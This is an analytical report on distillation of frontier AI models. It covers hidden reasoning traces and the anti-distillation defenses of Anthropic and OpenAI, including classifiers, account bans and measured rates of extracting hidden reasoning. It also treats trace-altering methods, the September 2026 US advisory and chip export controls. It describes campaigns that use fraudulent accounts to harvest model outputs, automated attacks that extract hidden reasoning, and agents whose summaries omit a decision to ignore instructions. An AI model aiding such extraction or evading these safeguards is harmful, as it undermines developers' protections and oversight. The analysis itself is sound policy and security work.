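A trace helps because it breaks one hard prediction into many easier ones. Suppose the question is what 17 × 24 is. If the saved text is only "408", the student has to get from the question to the answer in one step, and may memorize the number. If the text says that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the sum is 408, each step is easy to predict from the ones before, and the method works for other numbers too. Real traces also contain mistakes and the checks that caught them, which a short summary is likely to drop.

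Closed models usually give some explanation with their answers, so a student model that never sees their reasoning traces still has more to learn from than a bare answer such as "408".

A teacher model is also useful in ways that don't require seeing its reasoning, and hiding the reasoning does little to prevent these uses. Anthropic found distillers asking Claude to grade responses against a set of criteria, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Distillers can also have a model write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

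### From o1 to summaries

OpenAI began hiding traces in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which shows its whole trace. Because R1's weights are open, anyone can produce as many traces as their chips allow. DeepSeek used R1's output to train several smaller models.

Google and Anthropic both began showing less of their models' reasoning. Google initially showed Gemini's reasoning traces but later hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The article adds that some prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarizing long traces when it released Claude 4 that May.

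A developer far behind the frontier can still train on reasoning traces from R1 or one of its open-weight successors. Hidden traces matter most to the few open-weight developers near the frontier, who determine how far open-weight models lag behind it, because no open model is much stronger than their own.

### What a student loses without the full trace

In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces with one trained on summaries of them. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), the model trained on full traces solved 80.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent.

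The test has 500 tasks, so random error in the difference between two such scores is typically under three points. The 8.6-point gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks, although scores can also vary from one training run to the next. It is also larger than the 7-point gap between CAISI's scores on this test for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

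How much hiding the traces hampered copying depends on the student's score before training, which 许 does not report. If that score was *b*, the summaries cost the student this share of the improvement it would have got from full traces:

(80.4 − 71.8) / (80.4 − *b*)

| Assumed score before training | Share of the improvement lost |
|---|---|
| 40% | 21% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 70% | 83% |

A weak student model would have learned most of what the full traces could teach it from the summaries alone, while a strong one might have learned almost nothing from them. Both cases are realistic, since CAISI's 74 percent for V4 Pro shows that an open-weight model can have a high score to begin with. A single experiment could not cover both a small firm and a leading follower.

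OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a similar experiment. The teacher, a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a student model learned from the teacher's summaries and another from its full traces, then both went through a light round of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests with the largest text limit, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

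| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full traces were better in every row, but reinforcement learning made a bigger difference. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with summaries and reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high as the student with full traces but no reinforcement learning. A follower without traces can therefore recover much of the loss by doing more of its own training, which takes chips. But reinforcement learning did not reliably close the gap between the two students, which shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro and grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench.

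The result also reversed when the students had fewer tokens for reasoning. With about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6 percent. A likely explanation is that students learn to match the length of the reasoning they are trained on, so the one trained on full traces runs out of tokens. Full traces may therefore be worth less to a follower who wants a model that is cheap to run.

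Both companies sell the models they are protecting, and both would like outsiders to believe that reasoning traces matter. But OpenAI published the reversal, which weakens its own case, and it plans to repeat the work with other student models and training methods.

### The defenses of autumn 2026

People may still be able to obtain a reasoning trace that is hidden from the screen. Anthropic and OpenAI both found organized attempts to extract hidden reasoning in 2026, and Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude.

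Anthropic now restricts which models, conversations and accounts can use a stored trace. API accounts opened after August 31, 2026, cannot edit certain earlier parts of a conversation. Two-stage classifiers detect and block requests aimed at the protected reasoning. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep sending them, or bans the accounts. It has closed tens of thousands of these accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

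Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a number of reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

If distillers had been taking 10 billion tokens of reasoning a month, a 90 percent fall would leave them with 1 billion, and a 99 percent fall with only 100 million. Even 100 million may be useful. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues' *s1* trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning traces, and the model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. But mathematics is a narrow subject, and the model already knew a lot of it. Teaching a model to work on software for hours at a time probably takes far more examples.

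Anthropic's figure is also an internal estimate, and it may miss harvesting that nobody noticed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the full set of protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last. The reduction therefore shows that the defenses work against the campaigns Anthropic has seen, but it is weak evidence of how they would hold up against a well-funded opponent who has had a year to adapt.

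OpenAI measured how often attacks succeeded in its own tests, not how much data real distillers took. Automated attackers that adjusted to the model's responses extracted reasoning from an earlier request in 54 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 percent to 0.9 percent, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Because OpenAI ran every attack itself, these figures don't miss thefts that went unnoticed. However, they cover only the methods its attackers tried. 日本時事新聞 also notes that both the model and the defenses changed between the two tests.

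Neither company can protect the traces of other developers' models. Anthropic urged other developers and hosting companies to build defenses too, warning that distillers would otherwise turn to less protected models. Anthropic also can't take back the traces that distillers already have, though these will become less useful as newer models improve.

### The cost to legitimate developers

Anthropic says its classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. Even at that rate, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a day could have up to 1,000 blocked. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so a customer may pay for a legitimate request that Claude never answers. OpenAI's November document gives no false-positive rate.

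Some developers also had to rewrite their software. Programs that run an AI agent for hours often shorten the conversation as they go, for example by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming the results of earlier steps. With OpenAI's newer models, editing the conversation this way discards the reasoning that came after the edit. Redoing that reasoning costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation without changing what came before, and offers a tool that shortens conversations while keeping the later reasoning.

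Another objection is that customers need traces to supervise agents. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and that the trace is often the first sign of an agent going wrong, though it isn't fully reliable. A summary may leave out the sentence where the agent decided to ignore an instruction. The model's provider can still read the full text, but it doesn't know what each customer told its agents to do, so it is less likely to notice such a decision.

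许 reports that Anthropic has also given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which amounts to trillions of tokens. The company concedes that doing nothing would be easier, since distillers are paying customers and defenses are expensive. These costs make the defenses less certain to last, especially at a developer that needs the money.

### Outputs altered to spoil copying

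A developer could instead show customers a full trace and make it a bad lesson. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani and colleagues proposed doing this while the teacher writes. A language model normally chooses each token at random, favoring the likely ones. Their method adds a term to the score that decides how likely each token is to be chosen:

score(token) = log *p*(token) / τ + λ Δ(token)

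Here *p* is the probability the teacher would normally give the token, and τ sets how random its choices are. Δ estimates how much worse a student would become after training on that token. The developer doesn't know which model the student will be, so it calculates Δ on a small stand-in model. λ controls how far the teacher will depart from its usual wording to harm the student. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally, and at high values the teacher may make mistakes itself.

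The method has visible side effects. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows a trace that switches to another language partway through answering an English question. Checking only whether the teacher still gets the right answer would miss this. The newer method trains a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so the developer doesn't have to run the stand-in model for every token. A single setting controls the method's strength.

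*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that, in such work, traces that are harder to learn from also tend to sound less natural. An earlier method called DOGe preserved the teacher's reasoning but reduced the student's performance by only 4.38 percent. *Answer-then-Edit* tries to avoid this trade-off by presenting the reasoning in a more complicated way, so that the student learns the presentation but not the reasoning.

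*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman and Choraria, 2026) removes text from a reasoning trace instead of adding it. The method finds the key steps and deletes those that a reader could recover from the rest. People can still follow the argument, but a student model trained on the trace loses the steps that would have helped it most. Students trained this way consistently did worse on three sets of test questions, while the teacher's scores did not fall. But the larger teacher had only 12 billion parameters, and the students had 1 to 3 billion. A leading open-weight developer would be training a model hundreds of times larger than these students, and it might fill in a missing step as easily as a person can.

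*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes ways to modify a trace that would both make it less useful for copying and leave a watermark, a pattern that a student model picks up from the teacher's text and that the teacher's owner can later detect. A watermark could help prove that copying happened, though it doesn't prevent it. Earlier watermarks were sometimes detected in models that hadn't copied the teacher, so a copier could plausibly deny copying.

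Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. Altered traces would be awkward for the customers O'Shei has in mind, who want an accurate record of what the agent did. Telling them about the alteration would help. In June, Anthropic had to make Fable 5's hidden limits visible after researchers reacted badly to the secrecy.

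### Other reasons to hide a trace

When OpenAI launched o1, it said it was hiding the traces partly for competitive advantage. It also said that users might not want to read pages of rough working, and that it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring works best if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look respectable, and reasoning without that training may contain things no company would want to show its customers. Traces can also reveal personal information or a business's private instructions to the model.

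These reasons make the decision to hide traces hard to interpret. If Google had hidden Gemini's reasoning only to tidy up its app, the change would still have deprived followers of training data, but it would not have meant that Google planned further steps against copying. The defenses of 2026 are much clearer evidence of motive, because a company would not turn away trillions of tokens of paid traffic just to make its app tidier.

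Anthropic and OpenAI both present safety as a reason to prevent copying. A student model can learn its teacher's hacking or biology skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and the original developer has no control over how others release the copy. Safety and commercial concerns lead to the same defenses, so outsiders can't tell from the defenses which concern matters more.

### Hidden traces as a signal

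In September 2024, o1 was publicly known to hide its reasoning, before any follower had matched the model. Hiding the reasoning could plausibly make the model harder to copy, so an analyst might reasonably have predicted that the lag would grow.

Hiding reasoning traces in 2024 did not clearly slow copying, and now looks like a false alarm. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on several tests within months. Some analysts found that the gap widened after R1, but little else in the later estimates suggests a lasting slowdown.

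The lag might have been even shorter if OpenAI had published o1's traces, and no measurement can rule that out. But hiding them probably had little effect. DeepSeek trained R1 largely through its own reinforcement learning, and everyone else could then use R1 as an open teacher. Hidden traces could also be extracted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity in one extraction campaign to the first week of July 2026, almost two years after the launch of o1.

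Distillation as a whole matters enough for a real stop to show up in the lag. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several. If the factor is three, and the cost of a given level of performance falls by 3.6 times a year, as in the estimate based on Pilz and colleagues' figures, a follower with a fixed budget that lost distillation altogether would have to wait an extra

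log 3 / log 3.6 ≈ 0.86 years

or about ten months. Protecting traces should cost followers much less, because they would keep the answers, the summaries and the open teachers.

The amount of reasoning that distillers obtain would be a better signal than whether a trace appears on the screen, but only the companies can measure it, and they choose when to publish. This amount should change well before the lag does, because a follower needs perhaps three months to train a new model. The first models trained entirely after Anthropic's October announcement would therefore appear in early 2027.

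## The September 2026 US advisory and the enforcement of bans on distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' reasoning and also forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. According to Interconnects, academics and open-model builders in the US worried about such clauses in 2022 and 2023, but the worry died down later in 2024, and no company had acted against a small developer by February 2026.

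On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. Enforcing bans on distillation would lengthen the lag only if it stopped the copying and the followers depended on copying.

### What a company can do about a breach

Closing the offender's account is the quickest remedy, and it works on a customer with one account in its own name. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there reach it through "transfer stations", services that resell access from accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards.

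A company could also sue, but it would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then try to collect a US judgment in China. US copyright law is little help because it protects only works with a human author.

A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so the purchases may not have broken any agreement with Anthropic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct harvesting. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's.

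The ban may do the most harm to developers who obey it. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that an American company may not train a competing model on GPT or Claude outputs, but may build on a Chinese open-weight model, as Thinking Machines did when it used Kimi for its model Inkling. If Kimi was trained on Claude outputs, American developers who build on it lawfully gain some of Claude's capabilities.

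### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it took the complaint to Congress, and Google published a report on attempts to distill Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detailed account on February 23. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

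*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, says that a June disclosure added 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba. Anthropic's September report covered seven developers and gave counts for five. The daily rates below are simple averages.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
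| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times February's total. Better detection may explain some of the rise. SCSP also cautions that such figures are a provider's allegations, which no outside party has verified.

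The number of exchanges is a crude measure of what a student model learned. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers without telling the customers. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days. These exchanges saved Moonshot the cost of running its own model, whether or not it later trained on them.

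The number of accusations is therefore a poor signal. It rises when distillers take more, which should speed up diffusion, and also when companies catch more of them, which should slow it down. February's disclosure looks like a false alarm so far, judged over a twelve-month window. It came with promises of better detection and stricter access controls, so an analyst might have taken it as a sign that diffusion would slow. But Anthropic then measured far more harvesting over the summer, and the lag has not clearly grown since.

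### The "critical core" claim

In the September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the NSA, FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

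They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how far they would have fallen behind without it, since a developer will use a cheap input heavily even if it could manage with a more expensive one.

In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) identified the lists of copied models as the main news, but these lists raise further doubts. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, but at least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

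The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and V3.2 came late enough to have been trained on outputs from even Sonnet 4.5. This reading explains the list of models but not the dates, since Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, not mid-2025. It also weakens the argument, because the original V3 and R1 brought DeepSeek close to the frontier, and they couldn't have been distilled from models that didn't exist yet.

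DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025, the company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That is a fair warning to anyone who took the figure for the model's full cost, but DeepSeek had already said in its V3 report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

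The agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with the timing. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. That is long enough to collect examples for a last round of fine-tuning, but far too short to build a model of that size around them. According to Anthropic's September report, most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models. The attempt on Fable that the report describes was made by Z.ai, which gave it up.

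Moonshot's list even includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. Training on its outputs needs no fake accounts.

None of this makes the basic accusation false. Anthropic separately named five of the six companies (all but StepFun) and described their methods in much more detail. The two accounts may not be independent, though, because the agencies probably relied partly on what American companies told them.

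### China's answer and the missing sanctions

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. In July, before the advisory, China's government, however, accused the US of distilling Chinese models and of "AI hegemonism", according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* (2026).

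On September 9, China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis. As Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

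The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to unauthorized copying, so the ministry's point about neutrality doesn't answer their complaint. The legal point is stronger, because the advisory says that the companies violated terms of use, and a breach of contract is normally for the parties to resolve. But using the stolen cards and API keys is a crime regardless of the contract.

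*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* recounts that critics in the West have also called Anthropic hypocritical, because AI companies train on other people's writing without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). This history may affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but it doesn't change how much its rivals gain by copying Claude.

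The US government has so far threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. In a memo of April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to help companies build defenses and to hold foreign distillers accountable. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memo as part of a wider effort to unite American companies, agencies and Congress around one agenda. The center also notes that competing US developers had already begun to cooperate against distillation.

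The most discussed sanction was addition to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the government had added no companies to the list for distillation. Zhou describes a response of technical defenses, bans on government purchases and support for American open-weight models. A listing would restrict a company's supply of chips and software more than its access to Claude, which it already gets under false names.

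The advisory imposes no penalties. It recommends that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altering responses in this way resembles Fable 5's original hidden limits. A company following the advice would have to be confident that it had identified a distiller and not an honest customer.

### How much distillation explains

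Claims about how much Chinese models owe to distillation range widely. Anthropic wrote in February that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It made the point while arguing for export controls, which it has long supported, since Chinese progress would not show that the controls had failed if it rested on copying. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. Its evidence is a set of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, some of them about avoiding detection. The papers show that researchers want to distill frontier reasoning and know how, but they reveal much less about how far distillation improved Kimi or Qwen, especially as many of their authors work for the military or state institutes.

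Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told Congress in April that distillation can improve a model only so much. He called the distillation campaigns serious but argued that they don't fully explain Chinese progress. He cited innovations in Chinese papers that American researchers recognize as genuine, and the large Chinese presence at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives the most detailed case that developers don't depend on distillation. Distilled data mostly serves as a *cold start*, a set of examples that gets a model far enough to solve some problems. The large gains come later from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which another model's outputs can't replace. Even the cold start isn't strictly necessary. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, by reinforcement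 learning alone, although the result was less polished and took more effort. A developer can also generate many answers with its own model, keep the correct ones, train on them and repeat.

The same essay compares distillation with American companies' practice of paying firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts too, and its developers copy models mainly because it is cheaper and easier. If so, an effective ban would raise their costs and slow them somewhat, but they could still make good models.

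Claude may contribute a good deal to Chinese developers' reinforcement learning, although the essay argues that developers have to solve the real difficulties of this stage themselves. It identifies those difficulties as building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat at and checking answers reliably. Anthropic's September report describes Chinese developers using Claude for this work. Z.ai had it write tasks, solutions and tests and judge the outputs of other models. Alibaba used it to help develop training environments, and Xiaomi used it to rebuild environments from records of coding sessions.

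Lambert tried to judge the effect from the quantity of data. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the February total comes to 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's. The first round of fine-tuning for the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of examples, and Lambert thinks ten times that would be reasonable. MiniMax could therefore have gained noticeably, but DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Interconnects concludes that distillation was not a crucial factor for these companies, partly because using a teacher model well is itself a research problem, and the student model sometimes gets worse.

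Anthropic's later figures make that estimate look dated. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would come to

12.1 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 120 to 300 billion tokens

in two weeks of July. But DeepSeek had published V4 Pro in April, so that data can't have helped it. If Anthropic's counts are anywhere near complete, V4 Pro came within two to eight months of the frontier with very little help from Claude. That is some of the better evidence for independent skill, although DeepSeek may have copied other American models more.

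The best Chinese models did most of their catching up with the best American ones before the organized distillation campaigns, and fell further behind during them. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". According to SCSP's reading of an Epoch AI chart, the gap on the ECI shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. By November 2025 it had widened to about 9. The campaigns may still have helped, since the gap might have grown faster without them. Distillation may also have contributed to the earlier catching up, because developers could train on GPT-4's outputs in 2023 without an organized campaign. SCSP says that test scores alone can't distinguish homegrown progress from gains through distillation.

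People also disagree about whether distilled models are weaker than their benchmark scores suggest. The White House memo holds that they fall short of the original's full performance and only appear comparable on "select benchmarks". The longer lags on private tests are consistent with this. But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model can overtake the original if it has other sources of improvement. Interconnects notes that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, helped by training on Opus's outputs.

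Dependence on distillation probably varies between companies. Interconnect, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's, argued that developers inside large technology groups need distillation less because they have data from the group's other businesses. This was before Anthropic accused Alibaba, which has more such data than almost any other company. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had ever measured. Alibaba may still have needed Claude less than Moonshot did, but it clearly wanted Claude's data as well as its own.

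Epoch AI notes that a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Copying a rival's outputs does, since the leader has nobody better to copy, but it mainly helps a follower catch up. To get ahead, a follower needs better algorithms and data of its own. Epoch AI's guess that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold still seems the most reasonable estimate. At that level, distillation would shorten the lag by some months, which is a lot, but followers would still have to do most of the work themselves.

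### A test that has begun

In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that its new defenses had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. This makes it possible to check whether Chinese developers depend on that data. If they do, the models they train afterwards should trail further behind the frontier than their earlier models did.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the benefit survives. The earlier estimate of about ten months assumed that followers lost a threefold saving in compute altogether. If distillation still saves them a smaller factor *F*, and costs keep falling by 3.6 times a year, the lag should eventually grow by

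log(3 / *F*) / log 3.6 years

| Factor that remains (*F*) | Extra lag |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1 month |
| 2 | 4 months |
| 1 (no benefit left) | 10 months |

A 90 percent fall in data usually reduces the benefit by less than 90 percent, because a model usually learns the most from the first examples. If the lag grew by one month, the change would be undetectable because analysts disagree about how to measure it, but a four-month increase would probably be detectable if they kept to one method.

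No model released so far is a good test of this. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, but Moonshot launched it eleven days after Anthropic's announcement, so nearly all its training data must be older than the announcement. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Distillers can also keep using the transcripts they gathered over the summer.

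The early evidence comes from people inside the industry. On November 26, Reuters reported that Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, which it had planned to release that month. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to the version of the story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work.

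These accounts deserve some weight, because a person close to Moonshot had little reason to admit that the company distills American models. But the accounts are anonymous, and November had four days left. Large models are often late for ordinary reasons, and this one has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4.

Moonshot also began distilling Google's and Meta's latest models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. In the summer, Z.ai had similarly given up on copying Fable 5's hacking skills and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. The defenses have therefore made two of the best teacher models harder to use, but they haven't ended distillation. If the lag doesn't grow in 2027, distillation may matter little, or Gemini and Muse may be good enough substitutes.

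Comparing how models perform across different skills would help separate these explanations. Distillers mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, so losing access to Claude should hurt their models most in those areas. American open-weight developers who follow the terms of service could serve as a comparison group, because the new defenses should affect them much less. The comparison would be imperfect because some of these developers build on Chinese models.

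The bigger problem is that the US also restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power at almost the same time. Since November 19, data centers outside the US have needed an American licence to provide them with large amounts of it. Moonshot trains on machines it rents abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4's release around the middle of 2027. Z.ai has partly opened its own data center with Chinese chips, so if Moonshot's models are delayed and Z.ai's aren't, the computing rule is the more likely cause. If both companies' models are delayed by about the same amount, the safeguards are the better explanation, although one of Reuters' sources expects the rule to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 too.

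## US chip export controls and China's smaller computing capacity

The computing rule of November 2026 is the latest in a series of US export controls that began in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, which limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so a shortage of chips in China could lengthen the lag for everyone, but four years of controls have not clearly done so.

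### From the H800 to the H200

BIS rates a chip by its *total processing performance*, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its rating is about 16,000.

The October 2022 rule barred sales to China of chips that scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS removed the link-speed criterion, so the rule covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory.

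| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on fast chips with fast links | Less |
| October 2023 | Ban widened to the A800 and H800, and to Chinese companies' units abroad | Less |
| December 2024 | Ban on high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need | Less |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of chips (the AI Diffusion Rule) | None, since BIS chose not to enforce it |
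| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Less |
| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | More |
| September 2025 | Controls widened to companies that listed firms half own | Less, until BIS suspended the rule in November |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | More |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad in bulk | Less |

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. The Trump administration then let Nvidia sell it in return for a share of the revenue, but China's government discouraged companies from buying it.

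The H200 is a much stronger chip, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the volume of that chip sold for use in the US, and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

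BIS's rule on half-owned companies was even shorter-lived. BIS published it on September 30, 2025, and suspended it for a year starting November 10 (Federal Register, 2025).

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He later briefly lost his job because of a scandal. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the department's November rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

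*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 with its share of a server draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be equivalent to roughly a million H100s. If many of the chips are newer, they would provide more computing power than that.

The public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which is far too high for ordinary servers. The full estimate also relies on private data, so outsiders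 can't check it.

Enforcement has been uneven. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network dealing in $160 million of smuggled H100s and H200s, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. House Democrats are now seeking records on a Singapore case involving Nvidia because they suspect officials mishandled it (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Nvidia announced a larger compliance program three days before its CEO, Jensen Huang, testified (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026).

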